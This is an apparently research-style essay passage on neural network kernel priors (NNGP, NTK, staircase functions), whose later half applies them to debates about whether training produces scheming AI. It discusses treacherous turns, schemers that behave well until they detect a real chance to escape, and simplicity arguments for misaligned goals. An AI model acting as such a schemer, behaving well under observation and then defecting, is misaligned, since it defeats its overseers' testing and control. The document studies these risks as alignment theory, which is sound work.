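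This is good evidence that the optimiser accounts for part of the gap, but the experiment did not show the new kernel matching a block that trains all its weights. Sernau predicts a match at infinite width and leaves the test to future work. The kernel in the experiment was also finite and came from training only the output weights, so its infinite-width limit would be an NNGP kernel.

The staircase shows why the argument about expressiveness is not enough. A suitable infinitely wide network with frozen features can express x₁x₂x₃, but it has too few examples to pick that product out from 4,059 others. The Adam-like method in Sernau's formula still predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs, so the limit of m/4,060 applies to it too. The optimiser doesn't explain why the pooled networks lead on CIFAR-10 either, because Arora and colleagues trained them with plain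 SGD, as Lee and colleagues did in their basic comparison.

### A test of the equivalence theorem

Arora and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network makes almost the same prediction as NTK regression at any given test input. The theorem requires the network's output to be multiplied by a small constant, so that it starts close to zero.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, argue that this equivalence does not hold well in practice. They drew labels for 1,000 random 15-dimensional inputs from a Gaussian process whose kernel was an NTK, and used two thirds of the data for training. Over 50 repetitions, regression with that NTK had an average root-mean-square test error of 0.063, compared with 0.207 for a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units and 0.192 for a network with two such layers.

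Because of how the labels were chosen, no method can beat this NTK on average, but that doesn't explain why the networks did three times worse. Random starting functions can explain only a small part of the gap. Their covariance is the NNGP kernel, which is one part of the NTK, so in the infinite-width theory they could raise the error to at most 0.063 × √2, or 0.089. Unfinished training is a plausible cause of the rest, since patterns with small eigenvalues take a long time to learn and Liu and colleagues do not report the training error. The experiment shows that a very wide network with a small learning rate can still end up far from its NTK solution. It doesn't contradict the theorem, whose conditions the networks may not have met. In the earlier experiment with 100 networks of width 8,192, the outputs followed the NTK solution closely.

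Liu and colleagues also found that the NNGP had almost the same error as the NTK. They think this should be impossible if the theorem holds, because the NNGP describes untrained networks, which have learned nothing. But regression with the NNGP kernel uses the training labels. The two kernels also gave nearly equal average predictions in the example with two training points, where the infinite-width theory holds exactly.

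### Equal accuracy and equal behaviour

Almost all these comparisons measure accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. Two classifiers that each get 80% right can still disagree on up to 40% of the test images. Mingard's networks and Gaussian process, for example, had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 but tended to get different images wrong. Matching accuracy is even weaker evidence that two models agree on unfamiliar kinds of input.

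Lee and colleagues ran one such test on images they had cropped or shifted sideways. The infinite-width theory predicts that a convolutional network without pooling gains nothing from applying the same weights at every position, because the output layer has independent weights for each position and the kernel therefore compares features only at matching positions. One might otherwise expect weight sharing to help a convolutional network handle shifts better than a fully connected one.

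As expected from the theory, the wide unpooled network was much more accurate than the fully connected network on ordinary test images, but it lost accuracy just as quickly as the fully connected network did when the images were shifted. A narrower network with weight decay, which was further from the kernel regime, lost much less accuracy, and pooled networks lost the least. So a kernel can correctly describe how one network responds to unfamiliar inputs but not how another does, even when both have the same layers and differ in width and training method.

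### Which claims survive

The Oxford group's view holds up best on image classification, where a kernel fixed before training achieves most of a network's accuracy and architectural changes such as pooling improve both. The infinite-width prior fails as a general account of learning because its posterior mean has the same limit on staircase functions as any other fixed kernel. Nguyen and Barbier's results are compatible with a weaker claim about the finite-width prior.

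As critics of the kernel models argue, learned features let networks solve some problems with far less data, and a different optimiser would not remove that advantage. But a large change in a network's representations does not imply that it will generalise well, and on photographs fixed kernels often outperform trained fully connected networks.

None of these experiments directly tests a theory of corrected kernels, but the staircase restricts what such a theory can look like. For a fully connected network, the limit applies to every kernel that depends only on the architecture and the training inputs, so a useful correction must depend on the labels. It must also be large enough to rank one product above thousands that the uncorrected kernel ranks equally, which is difficult for a small correction to the infinite-width kernel. Kernels taken from trained networks can meet both conditions,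 but only after training has found the relevant coordinates.

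## Whether these priors say anything about goals and world models

In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which puts the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The discussion that followed turned to which prior to use, and Belrose proposed the NNGP as a realistic one for neural networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea but doubted that anyone could easily draw a conclusion about deception from such a prior.

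### From counting to a prior

Belrose and Pope consider a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples perfectly, and almost all of them get nearly every other sum wrong. Such networks still generalise to new sums, although someone who expected training to produce the more numerous kind of function would expect them to fail. Belrose and Pope conclude that the greater number of possible schemers is likewise no reason to expect training to produce a schemer.

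*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticised a report by Carlsmith, who agreed in reply that this reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, but did not think its failure there settled the question of scheming. SGD's success shows that it prefers some kind of model, which Carlsmith calls X, but this counts against scheming only if schemers are not X. Perhaps X means behaving the same way during and after training, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Perhaps X means being simple, in which case the question is whether schemers are simpler. Carlsmith added that good evidence about SGD's biases would quickly outweigh any counting argument.

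Hubinger said that people should use whatever prior is closest to deep learning and still allows theoretical reasoning. Belrose answered that the NNGP is exactly that, and that using the NTK to simulate training, perhaps with finite-width corrections, could make it more realistic. Hubinger called this the sort of counting argument worth making, but warned that the low-level properties of such a prior are hard to connect to high-level properties like deception. Belrose had never seen an NNGP counting argument and challenged Hubinger to make one.

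Hubinger did not claim to have proved that deception is likely, but finding a prior that ruled it out also seemed infeasible. Hubinger had once hoped that a preference for small circuits would rule out deception, but had given up on that and now expected more from experiments than from theory.

### Functions, weights and algorithms

Hubinger's main objection was that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, when they should have counted algorithms or parameter settings. Suppose the training data lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others pass through the same points and then go elsewhere. But a huge number of programs compute the line, because one can add any amount of irrelevant code to the shortest one. Counting programs therefore gives the line a large share of the total. A comment on the March 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*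 likewise objects that people making the case for scheming don't typically count functions.

Belrose thought the argument was most naturally read as counting functions, grouped by the goals they correspond to, and that counting parameters or programs made a weaker case. The talk in which Hubinger made the simplicity argument allowed either reading. When a listener asked what "model space" meant, Hubinger said it usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs, and that the two correspond closely.

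The NNGP removes much of this disagreement because it measures how many parameter settings produce each function. It is also a prior over networks of a fixed design, which was Belrose's condition for taking a prior seriously.

It does not count algorithms. Belrose suspected that Hubinger's argument needed three assumptions, and rejected all of them: that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements, that these algorithms resemble circuits or Turing machines, and that one can count them separately from the network and its function.

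A tiny ReLU network shows why the first assumption is doubtful. The larger of two numbers a and b is

b + φ(a − b), which also equals a + φ(b − a).

These formulas describe two networks that compute the same function. One has a hidden unit that becomes active when a is larger, and the other has a unit that becomes active when b is larger. Whether they use two algorithms or one depends on how finely we describe a computation, and a prior over functions doesn't require us to choose a level of description.

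A prior over functions can't distinguish networks that behave alike on every input for different reasons. This limitation may matter less for scheming than it seems, because a schemer that would never act differently from an honest model, whatever opportunity it had, would not be dangerous.

### The coin and the ReLU kernel

The video game in which the agent ran past the coin has a simplified version that we can solve exactly. Let the coin signal be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. Let the location signal be 1 or −1 in the same way, depending on where the end of the level is. The network receives the input

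(coin, s × location),

where s is the size of the location signal relative to the coin signal. A positive output means "go right" and a negative output means "go left".

In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the only training inputs are (1, s), with target +1, and (−1, −s), with target −1. The test input (1, −s) puts the coin on the right and the end of the level on the left. A positive output on this input points toward the coin, and a negative output points toward the end of the level.

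Take the ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. The training inputs point in opposite directions, so the kernel value between them is zero for both the NNGP and the NTK. Let u be the cosine of the angle between the test input and (1, s), which is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). All the inputs have the same length, so it cancels, and the average NNGP prediction is k₁(u) − k₁(−u). This simplifies to u. The NTK gives 2u divided by 2, which is also u. Both kernels therefore predict

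(1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

The same kernel gives the probability that a random network follows the location, given that it has the right sign on both training inputs.

| Size of location signal, s | Average prediction | Random networks that follow the location |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.60 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.60 | 71% |
| 10 | −0.98 | 94% |

When the signals have equal size, a network drawn from the prior is equally likely to follow the coin or the location. When the location signal is twice as large, most networks follow the location, and when it is half as large, most follow the coin. The calculation doesn't depend on what the signals mean. Changing the units of the location signal would therefore change which "goal" the network appears to have, without making either goal simpler to describe in words.

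For the real game, a researcher would have to compute the kernel of the agent's convolutional network on actual screens, but the question would be just as definite. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* suggests a similar test with photographs. If the training set contains a husky in the snow and a lion in the grass, the kernel should show which of the two a network will treat as more similar to a lion in the snow. This gives some indication of whether the network will rely on the animal or the background.

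If a network learns features, earlier training can change the effective value of s. In the earlier rich linear network example, pretraining made the feature kernel about ten times larger along the coordinate that had mattered. If that coordinate is location, this has the same effect as setting s to √10, and the prediction for the test input becomes −0.82. What a goal is about can therefore affect generalisation through earlier training, although it has no direct effect on the prior at random initialisation.

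### Low frequencies and the treacherous turn

Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. One of these is a preference for low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to behave well until it detects subtle cues that it is outside a test environment and could escape, and then behave very differently. In a comment on the essay, Belrose states that the NNGP has the low-frequency bias under weak assumptions about the activation function and the initial weights.

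The ReLU kernel gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose a network with one hidden layer outputs +1, meaning "cooperate", on a training input of length 1. Under the NNGP, its probability of having a negative output at another input of length 1 depends on the angle between the two inputs:

| Angle from the training input | Chance of a negative output |
|---|---|
| 10° | 4 in a billion |
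| 60° | 22% |
| 90° | 37% |
| 180° | 50% |

A treacherous turn is extremely improbable under this prior if the cue that would trigger it barely changes the input, but the prior is much less reassuring if a real chance to seize power looks quite unlike anything in training.

A subtle cue also need not produce a small angle inside a trained network. Language models have to react strongly to small changes in their input, because adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer. Training data require the model to learn such reversals but not to betray its designers, so the low-frequency argument still has some force. However, a model that learns features may represent small, meaningful differences as large ones. If the difference between a test and a real opportunity helps predict what happens next, the model may learn to separate the two widely, and the angle between the raw inputs will then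 be a poor guide. The low-frequency argument would need a kernel computed from the trained representation.

Belrose and Pope's other main consideration is depth. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower networks, which would struggle to carry out the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. This difficulty applies to a single forward pass, and it is smaller for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the model can spread a long chain over many passes.

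### Deception and the eigenfunctions

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives a mathematically precise simplicity prior, but its answer to what this prior implies for alignment is "Unfortunately, not too much." In its example with one-dimensional inputs, the kernel's eigenfunctions are mostly sine waves, and it is very hard to express "is this network deceptive?" as a combination of sine waves. The post expresses hope for future theorems, such as one showing that a given network is very unlikely to learn any algorithm that searches a tree of possibilities to a limited depth.

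One reader suspected that the sine waves were specific to the example and that realistic problems would have different eigenfunctions. The discussion that followed partly supports this. Eigenfunctions depend on the kernel and the distribution of the inputs, but not on the labels. They are sine waves when the inputs are spread evenly over an interval and the kernel hardly changes when all the inputs shift by the same amount. For fully connected networks on inputs whose coordinates are 1 or −1, they are products of coordinates, and for text they would be different again.

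Better inputs alone would not solve the problem of abstraction, because the hidden units of an infinitely wide network would still compute random functions of the text. Kernels from trained networks come closer to familiar concepts. Lin, for example, found eigenfunctions that picked out nouns and verbs in a small language model. Researchers can compare such eigenfunctions with agreed grammatical labels, but they have no labelled examples of deception by a capable schemer, because such a model would produce the same training outputs as an honest one.

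Another objection was that the NTK can't explain feature learning or transfer between tasks. One of the post's contributors questioned whether a theory of generalisation has to explain features, since Bayesian learning only multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and Solomonoff induction learns no features either. A prior that correctly predicted how networks generalise would be useful even if nothing in it corresponded to a hidden unit. The critic answered that any such prior would probably have to account for feature learning somehow, because features are part of what makes trained networks work.

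But fixed kernels also predict the wrong behaviour on staircase targets, so the reply is a better defence of priors over functions in general than of the NTK.

The post's own prior also did poorly on a very small test. After publication, a contributor compared it with a three-layer ReLU network trained on five points in one dimension. At one new input, the prior's most probable output was about 3, but the network had no spike there. At another, the prior's most probable output moved in the opposite direction from the network's. In the infinite-width theory, the most probable output at a new input is also the average output of trained networks, so a mismatch this large suggests a mistake in the code or a network far from the limit. The contributor suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a fault in the implementation.

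### Behaviour, representations and goals

A prior over functions is also a prior over how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, because a function has an output for every input. The coin calculation is an example. We can learn little from the fixed-kernel limits about what a model represents internally, because they leave the hidden units as they were at random initialisation. To say that a model has a goal is to interpret its behaviour, its internal representations, or both.

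Belrose and Pope defend what they call goal reductionism, on which talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. They contrast it with goal realism, which treats a goal as something more fundamental inside the AI that explains its behaviour. They illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog's aim has no such precise content, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

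Belrose and Pope also argue that finding an objective inside a system does not show what the system as a whole pursues. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, the planner might choose absurd plans that get extreme scores from the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They see no reason to expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrators, even though that could also prevent lawsuits.

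Carlsmith answers that explicitly represented goals help explain human behaviour. A person buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and have represented how the flight would get them there. An AI that reasoned about its aims in this way would be goal-directed in a fairly strong sense.

A prior over functions is more useful if Belrose and Pope are right that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour in some possible scenario. The complete function would then contain all the facts about the agent's goals, but somebody would still have to find the scenarios that reveal a goal and decide how to describe the behaviour. In the coin example, an agent that follows the location might be going to the wall or simply going right, and Langosco and colleagues had to make the wall permeable to find out which. If Carlsmith is right that explicit representations matter,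 even a complete list of outputs could leave out part of the explanation.

### What simplicity arguments assume

Some simplicity arguments for scheming depend directly on what a model has represented. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith cites Mingard's work as possible evidence that SGD favours simple functions even before it starts improving reward, but adds, "I haven't investigated this in any depth." Carlsmith thought the theoretical bound on the probability of complex functions looked close to vacuous, but the experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity seemed more substantive.

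Carlsmith also doubts that a preference for simplicity carries over from beliefs to goals. Simple hypotheses about the world are often true, which may explain why a learning method that favours them works well. But unless some form of moral realism is correct, there are no "true goals" that a simple goal could be more likely to match.

The case for schemers also depends on how much of a model's capacity a complicated goal uses. Carlsmith roughly estimates this for a model with a trillion parameters. If 1% of them represent concepts about as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity by leaving out honesty.

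Even that probably overstates the saving, since a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway and a goal only has to point to it. Carlsmith suspects that pointing to a complex concept adds hardly any more complexity than pointing to a simple one.

A model can reuse a concept in this way only if it has learned it. Hidden units in the fixed-kernel limits never learn concepts, which suggests that these limits can't test the pointer argument. This is an inference from the theorems without experimental support, but Gaussian-process mathematics makes it fairly precise. The eigenfunction coefficients are independent, so learning one exactly gives no information about another, even if the second pattern contains the first.

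Under the prior given by a fully connected network's fixed kernel, finding x₁x₂ in the staircase target doesn't make x₁x₂x₃ any more likely than a product of three unrelated coordinates. Picking a product of three coordinates out of 30 takes about 12 bits. A learner that could build on x₁x₂ would need to pick only the third coordinate from the remaining 28, which takes about 5 bits.

If an infinitely wide network has one output for predictions about the world and another for choosing actions, the two outputs are independent under the NNGP, and NTK training on one doesn't change the other. Anything the network learned about honesty by training on predictions therefore could not affect how it chooses actions.

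Removing the discount for reused concepts could favour either schemers or honest models. An honest model's goal takes a long description, while a schemer's can be short. But a schemer also has to work out what its designers want, what training rewards and when it is safe to defect, and without the discount all of that has to be described in full too. The fixed-kernel limits therefore neither support nor refute a simplicity argument based on reusing concepts.

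Fixed kernels also can't capture how training might change which goals are easy to learn. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a strong preference for simple goals, taken literally, might predict a model whose goal is to maximise hydrogen even if its training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible and suggests that concepts prominent in training might be easier to turn into goals. That would help honest goals as well, since training also makes the intended goal prominent.

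### Keeping the weights in the theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is a Bayesian theory that keeps the finite network and its weights. It compares regions of weight space, which can have the same training loss even when their networks use different internal computations and behave differently on new inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the theory to explain how training could favor a simple, misaligned solution even when the data uniquely specify the aligned one.

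Each region has a local learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the volume of weights with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered toward the region's minimum loss. If the excess loss near the best weight is w², the weights with excess loss below ε span a width of 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first width by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. A lower λ means a broader region, which counts as a simpler solution in this theory.

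Let u be the simple, misaligned solution and v the complex, aligned one. After n training examples, the logarithm of the posterior odds of u's region against v's is approximately

n × (loss of v − loss of u) + (λ of v − λ of u) × ln n.

If v has the lower loss, the first term favours v and grows in proportion to n. The second term favours u but grows much more slowly. Suppose v's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the odds favour u, the misaligned solution, by about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1. The odds are even at about 9,100 examples, and by 20,000 they favour v, the aligned solution, by more than 10⁴³ to 1.

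A successful schemer is a harder case because its training loss equals an honest model's. The first term therefore cancels, and more data of the same kind only strengthen the preference for whichever solution has the lower λ. If the two values of λ differ by 10, the odds in favor of the lower one are about 10³⁰ to 1 at 1,000 examples and 10⁴⁰ to 1 at 10,000. The formula does not determine whether the schemer or the honest model has the lower λ. Researchers would have to estimate that from trained networks, and would first need to know which ones were schemers.

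Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the aligned solution may often be the more complex one, since human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions that a shortcut can ignore. To address this, they propose connecting the theory with interpretability research, which tries to identify the computations inside a network. They present the theory as a proof of concept, not as an estimate of how likely misalignment is.

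It also leaves a gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, because most of its results describe a posterior distribution as the number of examples grows, whereas SGD follows a single path through weight space. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the hypothesis that the solutions SGD favours change over training steps much as those the posterior favours change with more data. In support, they cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learned to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Consistent with the theory, training first approached a simpler solution, with a lower estimated λ, and then moved to one with a higher estimated λ. In this case, the simpler solution generalised to new rules, while the later one had memorised the rules used in training.
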